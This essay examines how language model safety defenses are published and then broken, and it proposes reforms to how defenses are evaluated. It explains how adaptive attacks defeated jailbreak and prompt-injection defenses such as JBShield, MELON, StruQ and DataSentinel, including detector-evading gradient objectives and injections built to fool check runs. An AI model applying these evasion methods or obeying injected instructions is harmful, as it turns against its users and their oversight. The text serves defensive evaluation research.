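# Proposed reforms to the attack-defense publication cycle in language model safety research

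## How defenses are published, broken and replaced

A large literature on language model safety covers attacks, which make a model behave in ways its developer or user did not intend, and defenses, which are changes to the model or the system around it meant to stop attackers from causing a specified bad behavior. Since at least 2017, first with image classifiers and now with language models, researchers have published defenses with near-perfect test results, others have broken them, and new defenses with similar designs have replaced them. Critics of this cycle have proposed reforms to how the field tests, reviews and rewards defenses, from compulsory attack tests to cash bounties.

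One recent round began with *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), a defense against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce output its developer meant it to refuse. Its detector checks the model's internal activations for two patterns: a "toxic" pattern, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a "jailbreak" pattern, which separates jailbreak prompts from harmful requests made plainly. It flags a prompt only when both patterns are strong. A second component then shifts the activations so that the model gives a safe answer. In tests with nine jailbreak methods and five open-source models, the average attack success rate (the share of jailbreak prompts that worked) fell from 61% to 2%. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, accepted the paper for 2025.

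In May 2026, Derya and Sunar (2026) broke JBShield in *Revisiting JBShield* with a modified version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG is a standard attack that appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and uses the model's gradients to swap tokens step by step until the model is likely to comply. They added terms to GCG's objective that reduce both JBShield's toxic signal and the model's internal refusal signal. Because JBShield raises an alarm only when both of its patterns are strong, lowering one was enough to evade it. The original team had tried its own altered versions of GCG and reported 0% success on Llama-3-8B. On the same model, the new attack evaded the detector and drew unsafe output 46.2% of the time on average, and 53.4% in the strongest setting. Recalibrating the detector did not fix the vulnerability.

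Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement from the same family, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which measures the refusal signal at several layers and token positions and flags prompts with an unusual profile. Their best attack on RTV, made with full knowledge of its design, worked 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. No independent team appears to have published an attack on RTV, so it may be robust, but the evidence is of the same kind JBShield had in 2025, a low success rate for an attack by the people who built the defense. HiddenDetect, a closely related defense that also scores prompts by their similarity to a refusal signal, has already been broken. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which also proposes a new detector, reports an attack that cut HiddenDetect's detection rate to near zero.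 On two models, 78% and 90% of attacks evaded HiddenDetect and drew harmful output.

Tests have shown that some defenses against prompt injection kept a flaw of the defense they replaced. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in data a model reads, such as an email or web page, that turns the model against its user's intent. StruQ, an early defense, fine-tunes a model to follow the user and ignore instructions in the data. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that known hand-written injections almost never worked against StruQ, while GCG worked in about 60% of cases. *SecAlign* (2024) kept the fine-tuning approach, trained the model to prefer answers to the user's request over answers to the injected one, and reported far better resistance to optimized attacks. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) then re-tested both defenses on a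 wider range of injected tasks, because the original figures came mainly from one injected request to print a fixed phrase. GCG's results differed significantly from the original ones, and a version adapted to the two defenses scored about 0.20 higher still on a scale from 0 to 1. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) places the newer SecAlign++ in the same family.

*DataSentinel* (2025) also builds on an earlier defense, known-answer detection, in which a second model receives a secret key, an instruction to repeat it, and the suspect text. If the model does not return the key, the text has presumably hijacked it. *DataSentinel* makes detection more sensitive by training the second model to be easier to hijack. But the instruction and the key are still in the same prompt as the attacker's text, and *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) shows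 that injected text can get the model to return the key anyway.

### What a success rate measures

All of these figures depend on a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. The attack on JBShield requires the model's weights and knowledge of the detector, so it is weaker evidence about systems whose owners keep both private. But Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argued in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a convincing threat model must grant the attacker at least the model's architecture, its training algorithm and the ability to query it. They also saw no point in limiting the attacker to a few thousand steps of computation, because a defense that makes attacks ten times slower is no more robust. By that standard, the 13-fold increase in the effort needed to attack RTV is little evidence of robustness.

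Attack success rate (ASR) commonly means either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose a team tests a defense on 100 harmful requests, trying each with ten published jailbreak templates, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, each on a different request. The ASR is 2% of attempts but 20% of requests. This is a static evaluation, which uses a fixed set of attacks whose makers knew nothing of the defense. An adaptive evaluation designs or optimizes attacks against the specific defense. Suppose an attacker who has studied the same defense works on each request until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. If the attacker succeeds on 70 of the 100 requests, the ASR is 70% of requests.

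A static set of attacks also covers only a small part of what attackers have tried. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks counted 2,521 distinct attack groups in 932 papers from 2023 to early 2026, and estimated that about a fifth of newly reported attacks were genuinely new. They sorted attacks by target and technique into 24 cells and found that three widely used benchmarks covered at most six. The totals are approximate because they used a language model for most of the sorting.

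Athalye and colleagues count an attack as adaptive only if the attacker builds it after the defense is complete. Authors who patch a defense in response to an attack need a new attack on the patched version, much as machine learning researchers hold back test data until the model is final.

### From image classifiers to language models

The earliest counts of broken defenses come from research on adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier gives the wrong label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose them and evaded all ten. One detector, which they rebuilt and tested on handwritten digits, caught 98.5% of attack images made without knowledge of it. When they attacked the defended model directly, they succeeded every time, with images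 that needed only about 10% more alteration than before. Another detector worked on the digit images only because their borders are almost always blank and attacks left faint marks there, a clue that was missing in color photographs. Only a method that randomly switches off parts of the network made attacks much harder. On photographs it forced about five times as much alteration, which was still too little for a person to notice.

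The following year Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients. A gradient tells an attacker's optimizer how to change the input, and these defenses disrupted this signal without removing the inputs that fool the model. Under each paper's own threat model, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly. One of the defending teams had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, but an attack that averaged over the defense's random choices reduced its classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The two defenses that held both used adversarial training, which trains a model on attack examples. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training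 as empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly with model size and does not carry over to other threat models.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) reports that over 50 defenses from top machine learning venues have been broken. The studies behind that number date from 2018 to 2020, so it reflects the image-classifier era. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reports breaking 12 language model defenses, most with attack success rates above 90%.

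### Three causes

Nicholas Carlini, who contributed to most of these studies, named three causes in a short essay, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020). He had just spent two months helping to break thirteen more defenses.

Evaluating defenses is hard, especially for people who come from machine learning and lack the habits of computer security. Ten of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack, but the attacks were too weak. Qualified reviewers are also scarce. The three main machine learning conferences had each drawn between 50 and 100 defense papers in their latest rounds, so a few would get through because no expert read them. Authors also have little reason to attack their own work hard. Someone who spends six months building a defense and then breaks it is left with a negative result, which venues do not accept. Carlini did not suspect bad faith, and thought authors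 skimp on thorough attacks because of this incentive, the time such attacks take and the lack of any requirement to run them.

These are the impressions of an experienced attacker, who offered no data to separate one cause from another. The JBShield researchers attacked their own detector and stopped at a 0% success rate. An outsider cannot tell whether they lacked the technique or the motive to go further, and both explanations fit equally well. This matters for reform because the main proposals act on different causes.

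| Reform | What changes | Cause it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Required adaptive evaluation | Authors must attack their own defense with methods aimed at it | Hard evaluation |
| Automated attack tests | Authors run a standard attack program and report the result | Hard evaluation; scarce reviewers, who get a result they can check |
| Held-out attacker team | Outsiders attack the defense with methods its authors do not see in advance | Hard evaluation; authors' weak motive |
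| Paired attackers | Outsiders work with the authors before publication, and the authors respond | Hard evaluation; in part, authors' weak motive |
| Registered report | Reviewers accept the question and methods before results exist | Authors' weak motive |
| Refutation track | A venue publishes papers that overturn earlier claims | Unpublishable negative results, though mainly for outsiders |
| Bounty | A defense's owner pays anyone who breaks it under stated rules | Hard evaluation; authors' weak motive, by paying others to do the attacking |
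| Red-team arena | Many people attack many models or defenses on a shared, scored platform | Hard evaluation; scarce expertise |
| Narrower problems and claims | Authors claim less, under a tighter threat model | Hard evaluation; authors' weak motive, if venues accept modest results |

Required adaptive evaluation gives authors a standard and automated tests give them a tool, but authors still attack their own defenses, and one who finds a fatal flaw still loses the paper. A registered report removes that risk because the venue agrees in advance to publish whatever the result. It doesn't make authors better at attacking, though, so a weak attack plan could pass review and the venue would still have to publish the weak result.

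### What would count as evidence

A reform succeeds if it makes published robustness claims more reliable. Changes in behavior, such as researchers running more adaptive tests or more people working on attacks, are the easiest to show, but even large improvements in behavior can occur without any gain in reliability. The share of defenses tested adaptively rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, yet *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke all thirteen defenses it examined.

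Better evidence for a reform is that it leads someone to find flaws before publication that would otherwise have come out afterwards. Finding each flaw early benefits the paper concerned, but readers cannot tell from the number found how many remain. Authors may fix the one flaw an attacker reported and publish a defense that still has others.

The strongest evidence for a reform would be a higher survival rate, which is the share of published defenses whose claimed robustness still holds after later independent attack. Readers rely on those claims, so a reform helps them if papers under it survive more often than comparable papers outside it. Few existing studies give a usable rate, because attackers usually pick the defenses they find interesting. The 2018 study comes closest. It covered every ICLR paper of one kind except two defenses with mathematical proofs and one that claimed robustness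 only against attackers without access to the model. Two of the nine defenses it covered held.

Defenses published under a voluntary reform could survive much more often than others even if the reform had no effect, because careful teams may be more likely to opt in. Suppose defenses from careful teams survive 70% of the time and those from hurried teams survive 20% of the time, with or without the reform. If careful teams write 80% of the papers that opt in and 20% of those that do not, survival will be 60% inside the reform and 30% outside it. Random assignment would remove this bias. A conference could reduce it by imposing the rule on every defense paper from a given year, but authors who expected their defenses to fail could submit elsewhere, which would lower the survival rate of the comparison group.

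Unequal scrutiny also distorts the rate. Schwinn and colleagues expected fewer outsiders to test language model defenses than had tested image defenses, because the models are expensive to run and current attacks are inefficient. A defense that nobody has attacked looks the same as one that has survived attacks. This bias can also make a reform look worse than it is, since a bounty draws attackers to the defenses it covers and not to others. A fair comparison would therefore need equally skilled attackers, equal budgets and equal time in public view for both groups of papers.

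## Requiring adaptive evaluation before publication

The most direct reform would require authors to attack their own defense with methods designed for it before a venue accepts the paper. Most researchers proposing image defenses were doing this by 2020, so there is a record of how much it helps.

### Robustness as a worst case

A claim of robustness concerns the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a set of guidelines for testing image classifiers, gives one common definition: the largest error an attacker can cause on each image with any change of a permitted size, averaged over all images. The definition also works for language models, but the threat model has to set the limits on an attacker because no natural measure of size limits what the attacker can write.

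Let A be the set of attacks that the threat model allows within a given budget. Let s(a, x) equal 1 if attack a produces target behavior x, and 0 if it does not. Over N target behaviors,

worst-case ASR = (1/N) × the sum over x of [ the maximum over a in A of s(a, x) ]

The worst-case attack success rate (ASR) is the share of target behaviors for which at least one allowed attack works. Nobody can compute it, because the allowed attacks include every text an attacker could write. An evaluation tries only some of them, and the untested attacks can only raise the rate, so a measured ASR is a lower bound. If a paper reports 2%, the true worst case could be anywhere from 2% to 100%.

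The order of the two operations in the formula matters. Suppose one attack works on 50 of 100 behaviors and another works on 30 of the others. Their separate ASRs are 50% and 30%, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds on 80%. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues ask authors to record whether any attack worked on each input.

Random testing is a poor substitute for searching for the worst case. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials. Those odds don't apply to an attacker who deliberately searches for the failure.

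The 2019 guidelines also specify that the attacker should know everything about how the defense works. The defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Athalye and colleagues hold that a low limit on an attacker's computing power means little, and the guidelines take the same position. Nasr and colleagues apply this view to language models. They accept that a defense can be secure if, as with encryption, breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, but they don't consider a defense secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

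### The steps of an adaptive evaluation

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as the same loop, in which the attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them against the defended system, selects the promising ones and updates whatever produces the candidates. Before the loop starts, the attacker has to work out what the defense relies on and turn that into a score.

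Their attack on MELON, a defense against prompt injection in models that use tools such as email, illustrates the process. MELON runs the model twice, once on the user's request (the real run) and once on a harmless request to summarize what the tools returned (the check run). If a tool call from the real run also appears in the check run, the instruction presumably came from the data, and MELON flags it. The defense assumes that injected text will affect both runs alike. The attack's objective is therefore to find text that triggers the attacker's tool call in the real run but not in the check run.

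On Meta's open model Llama-3.3 70B, a fixed attack got past MELON in 23% of test scenarios. A search that optimized injections against the defended system, without information about MELON's design, succeeded in 76% because it happened to find text that triggered the tool only in the real run. When the researchers gave the search full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, it soon produced injections that acted differently depending on the model's task, and the success rate rose to 95%. Derya and Sunar's 2026 attack on JBShield also started from the detector's rule for raising an alarm.

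A search that receives only a record of success or failure has nothing to improve on until it first succeeds, so Nasr and colleagues also gave their search the defended system's output and a grade from 1 to 10 from a second model. An optimizer will exploit any gap between the grade and real success. In one setup against StruQ, the attacking model learned to repeat a string many times because language models tend to echo repeated text. This attack scored well but was not evidence of a weakness in StruQ. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

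The last step is to raise the budget until success stops rising. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of attack steps, and if more attacks succeed, the original number was too small. This matters because progress can be sudden. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model against DataSentinel, all its early attempts failed. Midway through training, it found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable attack. Researchers who stopped early would have reported a near-zero attack success rate.

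Accuracy can level off under one attack even though a stronger attack would lower it further, as one of the image defenses broken by Tramèr and colleagues shows. The defense trains a group of models to make different mistakes, and its original evaluation reported that it classified 48% of images correctly under attack. Tripling the size of each attack step cut that to 26%. Increasing the number of steps from ten to 50 cut it to 20%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%. More steps made no difference, so the attack passed the doubling test. Then the researchers ran the attack three times per image, which brought accuracy to 7%, and switched to an attack that searches from a different starting point, which brought it to 5%. Repeating that attack a few times brought it to zero. Accuracy had levelled off for one method with one set of starting points, but the definition takes the maximum over all methods.

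### Twelve language model defenses

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, a team drawn mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and universities, applied this approach to 12 published defenses. They chose them to cover a wide range of techniques:

- Three work through the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data, and RPO adds a prompt optimized to block harmful requests.
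- Three train the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, a later version of SecAlign.
- Four are separate filters that classify text as safe or unsafe: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- DataSentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know.

For each defense, the team chose the attacks they thought most likely to work from four families. The gradient attack was GCG as originally published, which they used only on RPO because they consider gradient methods unreliable on language models. In the reinforcement learning attack, a model without safety training writes a candidate, sees the target's response and a score, and tries again for five rounds. It runs 32 separate sessions per target, and training then adjusts the model toward what scored well. The search attack keeps a pool of candidates and has Gemini 2.5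 Pro rewrite the best of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth family was human attackers, whom the team recruited through an open contest.

The search attack ran on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools to do office tasks while an attacker plants text in the data the model reads. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attack worked. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo.

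| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
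| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini with no defense, so even a defense that did nothing would have looked flawless in that test. The search attack succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

Results for the other defenses were similar. MetaSecAlign had a reported ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack succeeded in 96% of scenarios. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and the gradient attack succeeded on 96% against RPO. The attack on StruQ worked in every case tested. DataSentinel reported missing almost no injections, but the new attack got past it every time, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as if there had been no defense.

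Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got through several filters stacked together. Some filters also made the system much less useful. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 74% with no defense to 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard. PIGuard resisted attacks best on that model, with 71% succeeding, but the researchers doubt it would keep that advantage if it were tuned to block fewer harmless inputs.

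### The contest

More than 500 people competed in the contest for $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges combined a model, a task and sometimes a defense. Competitors wrote text for the model to read, watched its reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. The shortest successful entry on each challenge won $200, which another competitor could take by finding a shorter one, and the overall winner got $8,000. Competitors didn't know which model they faced or that a defense might be in place, so they had less information than attackers should have under the threat model.

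Participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Nasr and colleagues report that at least one participant beat each challenge, but their detailed figures for the share of submissions that worked include a few rates of 0.0%. Both can be true only if the team rounded those rates or counted success more strictly when calculating them.

MELON also looks better when judged by the share of submissions that succeed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% worked with it. A service that blocks users after a few failed attempts might find that reduction valuable, but some submissions still got through, which is what matters if an attacker can keep trying.

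People and the search attack were tested against the same defenses in 29 scenarios. A single run of the search, with up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 69% of them. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, but up to several hundred people attempted each one. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, and think the search would improve considerably with several independent runs. The comparison suggests that many different attackers together find more than any one of them does, but it is weaker evidence about whether a person is better than a program.

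### Limits of the results

Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test procedure, so their results cannot be used to rank the 12 defenses. They say that their automated methods are less reliable than the standard attacks on image classifiers, and that defense designers should not treat these automated methods as the target to beat. They also believe that a larger budget would raise attack success rates against GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

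The 12 out of 12 result also doesn't show how often defenses fail across the field, because the team picked the defenses for variety. They left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted data. Injected text cannot change a plan that already exists, so the attack would have failed in most of their chosen scenarios. They note that such designs suit a limited range of tasks and make the system less useful. Still, leaving out the designs expected to hold makes the field look worse than it is.

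The gap between the fixed and adaptive figures also reflects both persistence and adaptation to the defense, because the fixed attack used one template while the search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search rarely needed many queries, with a median of between 13 and 46 before its first success, depending on the defense.

### When authors had already attacked their own defenses

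These results show what happens when outsiders run adaptive attacks after publication, but not whether requiring authors to run them beforehand would help, because Nasr and colleagues did not compare defenses whose authors had done so with the rest. The closest thing to a natural experiment is the 2020 study of thirteen image defenses, which is inconsistent about how many of the authors had tried adaptive attacks. The abstract implies all thirteen, the introduction has "almost all", and Carlini's essay from the same year gives the number as ten. The case studies support ten. Tramèr and colleagues found no adaptive analysis in two of the papers, one that compresses images before classifying them and one that changes the training objective. They found no explicit adaptive analysis in a third, EMPIR, although its code included part of what an adaptive attack needs.

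All thirteen defenses failed. Groups of ten and three are too small to reveal a modest benefit from self-testing, but a large benefit would probably have let at least some of the ten self-tested defenses survive.

"Broken" covers a range of outcomes, because the study aimed to show that each claim was too high. The three defenses without an adaptive analysis ended up at or near the level of an undefended model. Of the ten that had one, several also fell to zero, while others kept some accuracy under attack. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, went from 35% to 15%. A defense built from adversarially trained detectors went from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. Mixup Inference, which blends each input with other images, went from about 57% to 44%, but the underlying model alone scored 42.5%. Much of the accuracy these three kept came from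 adversarial training or the underlying model, so they are weak evidence that self-testing made the claims more accurate.

The reasons the original attacks failed are more informative than the count. The ME-Net paper evaluated its defense with a technique that had defeated similar defenses, but did not handle the new defense's randomness properly. It restarted the attack several times instead of averaging over many random choices at each step. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that several papers had similarly reused an attack that was adaptive against an earlier defense.

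The detector defense had a subtler problem. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to survive because its evaluation seemed to do everything right. But the attack used in that evaluation tried to raise the scores of all the detectors for wrong classes when it needed to fool only one, which wasted most of the change it could make to the image. A speech-recognition defense failed for a more ordinary reason. One of the three attacks in its paper was almost exactly what Tramèr and colleagues would have written, yet it sometimes failed even with unlimited distortion, which should be impossible. When they implemented the attack as described, it worked every time. A bug in the original attack code is the likely explanation, but the code had not been released, so nobody could confirm it.

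Each successful attack was simpler than the one in the original evaluation and used techniques already in the literature. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the problem was the evaluation method, and that no single attack would have broken all thirteen defenses.

The study also could not include defenses that were never published. If a team breaks its own defense and drops it, the requirement has worked. The requirement could therefore reduce the number of bad defenses that get published, even if every published defense were still broken. Nobody seems to have counted abandoned defenses, so this benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

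### From guideline to venue rule

The norm's wording has changed little since 2019, when Carlini and colleagues called the adaptive evaluation the most important section of any defense paper. They considered tests against an attacker unaware of the defense to be of very limited use. Their checklist includes stating a threat model, attacking the complete defense, adjusting the attack's objective to it, and releasing code and trained models. They warned against applying the list mechanically because, in their view, an ineffective defense could pass every item, and some of the strongest defenses known at the time did not.

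In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues described adaptive attacks as the de facto standard for evaluating defenses, but that standard did not carry over to language models. Nasr and colleagues judge that language model defenses are now evaluated worse than image defenses were a decade ago. In their account, researchers mostly reuse fixed sets of known attack prompts, or run a general-purpose attack such as GCG unmodified and with a small budget. JBShield is a partial exception because its evaluation used a modified version of GCG.

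Nobody appears to have counted how many language model defense papers include an adaptive evaluation, as researchers have done for image defenses. The closest survey is *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025), which reviewed all 72 papers centered on language models that leading security and software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. About half of them concern the safety or security of the models themselves, and the rest use models for tasks such as finding software bugs. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls, including test data that leaked into training and conclusions drawn from one model and applied to another. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and authors had discussed only 15.7% of those present. The nine pitfalls did not include a missing adaptive attack, but two reviewers per paper and a written guide would be enough to count the defense papers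 that include one.

The survey is relevant to whether peer review could enforce a rule, because these papers had passed review at some of the most selective venues in the field and most of their pitfalls went unmentioned. It also adds an item that the 2019 guidelines had less reason to stress, which is reporting the exact model version. Evertz and colleagues found that robustness to jailbreaks varied between snapshots of the same model and with how heavily its weights had been compressed, so an attack result for "GPT-4" or "Llama" is hard to check without the exact version.

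Formal rules have expanded since Carlini's 2020 essay, but to cover other topics. The 2025 submission checklist for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, included questions about limitations, reproducibility, statistical significance and computing resources, among other things, but none about adaptive attacks. Whether a defense paper must include an adaptive attack has depended largely on whether a reviewer asks for one.

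### Cost

The first objection to a firm rule is that adaptive evaluation takes too much compute, which is a fair objection for some methods. Standard GCG uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimize a single 20-token string. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that adversarially training one variant of ME-Net would take about ten years of processor time, and they did not try. The search attack on language model defenses needs much less compute. It uses at most 800 queries per scenario, so the whole AgentDojo subset takes at most 64,000 queries for each pairing of model and defense, and usually far fewer.

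Researchers who propose a defense can test it against adaptive attacks with less effort than anyone else, because they already have it running. Carlini and colleagues recount that when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke the ICLR 2018 defenses, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them. Requiring researchers to release the code, the model and a simple way to query the system would reduce the work for everyone who evaluates the defense later. Nasr and colleagues recommend that academic researchers do this and also spend some time trying to break the defense by hand.

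Adaptive evaluation is likely to require more queries as the underlying models improve. The search attack needed a median of 13 queries to find its first success against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against undefended GPT-5 Mini, it needed a median of 58 and found no successful attack in a quarter of the scenarios. The harder a model is to attack without a defense, the more an evaluation with few queries will overstate the effectiveness of any defense added to it.

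### Authors as their own attackers

Under a rule of this kind, the researchers who propose a defense still run the attacks on it. Carlini and colleagues quote Richard Feynman's first principle of research, "you must not fool yourself—and you are the easiest person to fool." They add that errors in security work are unusually hard to notice, since an attack that fails because of a mistake looks just like one that fails because the defense is good. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, say that a defense's designers are often in the best position to find its weaknesses.

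The two views are compatible. Authors know their defense best, but they are few and have the least reason to break it. In the contest, no one who worked through all 29 scenarios succeeded in more than 75% of them, while the crowd together succeeded in all of them. A small team that tries hard to break its own defense is in roughly the position of a lone competitor, and would need outside attackers to come closer to the crowd's results. Such help is scarce after publication. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers that proposed new defenses, only one set out to re-test earlier ones.

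### Judging the strength of an attack

The most serious objection is that reviewers have to decide whether a low attack success rate reflects a strong defense or a weak attack. Carlini and colleagues list checks that let reviewers spot some weak attacks without running new experiments. An attack that uses knowledge of the defense should succeed more often than one that doesn't. The success rate should also rise with the attack's budget and reach 100% when there is no limit on changes to the input.

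Tramèr and colleagues found several published defenses that failed such checks. In one setting, the adaptive attack on Mixup Inference did barely better than an attack that ignored the defense. Another paper included a graph showing nearly 40% accuracy at a distortion level high enough to turn any image into a plain gray square, where no classifier can do better than guess. The paper presented this graph as crucial evidence that the defense was robust. Both papers passed peer review. Requiring these curves would help only if reviewers knew how to read them, and the paper on the detector defense contained almost no visible sign of a problem.

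The gray-square test has no obvious equivalent for language models, because nobody has defined a largest possible change to a text. Another check from the 2019 guidelines does carry over. Authors can run their attack on the same model without the defense, and on an older defense that others have already broken. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the new defense is weak evidence that the defense works. In the AgentDojo results, the search attack succeeded in 47% of scenarios against Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, and in 75% with no defense, so part of Spotlighting's apparent protection comes from the attack's limits. Reviewers can see this from the undefended result alone, so a venue could require that result even if it had nobody qualified to judge the attack.

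## Automated attacks as a minimum test

Under this proposal, every new defense must withstand a standard automated attacker before publication, and the paper must report the result. Because anyone could run the attacker, reviewers could check the result without judging the authors' skill. Authors could still add their own attacks. Researchers have built three generations of such programs: fixed sets of attacks, tools that search for an attack suited to the defense, and AI agents that write the attack.

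### Fixed attacks and public leaderboards

For image classifiers, the standard program is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as broken if any of them works. Two are versions of the usual gradient attack that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs. The user has nothing to tune. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) reports that AutoAttack lowered the published accuracy of many defenses by up to 10%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy against it.

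JailbreakBench and HarmBench are the closest equivalents to AutoAttack for language models. Each provides a shared list of harmful requests and an automated judge that decides whether a model's answers fulfill them. Both also collect attacks, but a team can use the requests and judge with any attack it chooses, so a HarmBench score doesn't represent one level of attack the way an AutoAttack score does.

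### Searching for an attack that fits the defense

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every defense. Yao and colleagues noticed that experts who break defenses by hand reuse the same techniques, so they built Adaptive AutoAttack to combine them automatically. Its building blocks are attack algorithms with their settings, the objective the attack tries to maximize, and changes to the network that make it easier to attack, such as removing a layer that disrupts gradients.

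The tool first tries removing or replacing each suitable layer and keeps the version of the model that a simple attack breaks most often. It then tests 64 candidate attacks on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, and repeats this with more images until one attack remains. It runs the search again on the images that the chosen attacks have failed on, and ends with a sequence of three attacks. An altered image counts as a success only if it also fools the unmodified model.

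Yao and colleagues tried the tool on 24 models. On ten, it successfully attacked 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more images than AutoAttack. On the other 14, it did about as well, typically in half the time. The largest gap was on a defense that rejects suspicious images. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 77.6%, while the new tool reduced it to 39.5% with three attacks and 26.9% with eight. The defense's designers had already reduced it to 31.6%, far below AutoAttack's result, with attacks that included one made for this defense.

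The tool can only combine techniques that someone has put into it. When Yao and colleagues removed the technique that experts had used to reduce one defense's accuracy to 0.16%, the tool found a substitute that reduced it to 2.3%. They expect that experts will still be needed to invent new kinds of attack.

The time limit also matters. One defense kept 64.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and 63.6% under the search with its normal limit of a few seconds per image, so it would have passed both tests. With a limit of 30 seconds, accuracy fell to 17.7%. The longer search took 38 hours on one graphics processor, compared with less than two for the shorter one.

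### Survival rates for image defenses

Yao and colleagues also attacked five of the top models on RobustBench. These had between 57% and 63% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the search changed those figures by at most 0.08 percentage points. Readers could therefore trust the top RobustBench results, at least against attacks of this kind. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern across the field: among defenses without a mathematical guarantee, only adversarial training and its variants had held up over time.

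It is less clear that the leaderboard caused this. All five models extend adversarial training, which had already held up in the 2018 study of ICLR papers, two years before AutoAttack existed. The leaderboard may have helped mainly by drawing attention to the approach that worked.

AutoAttack, a free standard program, would clearly have caught some failures early. In one case that Zimmermann and colleagues examined, the original evaluation reported 32% accuracy under attack. One of AutoAttack's gradient attacks cut that to 8%, and its smallest-change attack cut it to 0.7%. But nobody seems to have checked whether defenses hold up more often when their papers report AutoAttack results, or whether more have held up since 2020.

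### Testing the attack with a planted weakness

Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a way to test the evaluation of a defense. They modify the defended model so that a successful attack is certain to exist, then check whether the attack used in the evaluation finds it. If it doesn't, that attack's failure against the original defense is only weak evidence that the defense works.

For an ordinary image classifier, the test has four steps:

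1. Take one image and make two groups of altered copies. Copies in the first group differ slightly from the original, and copies in the second differ by the full amount that the threat model allows.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart.
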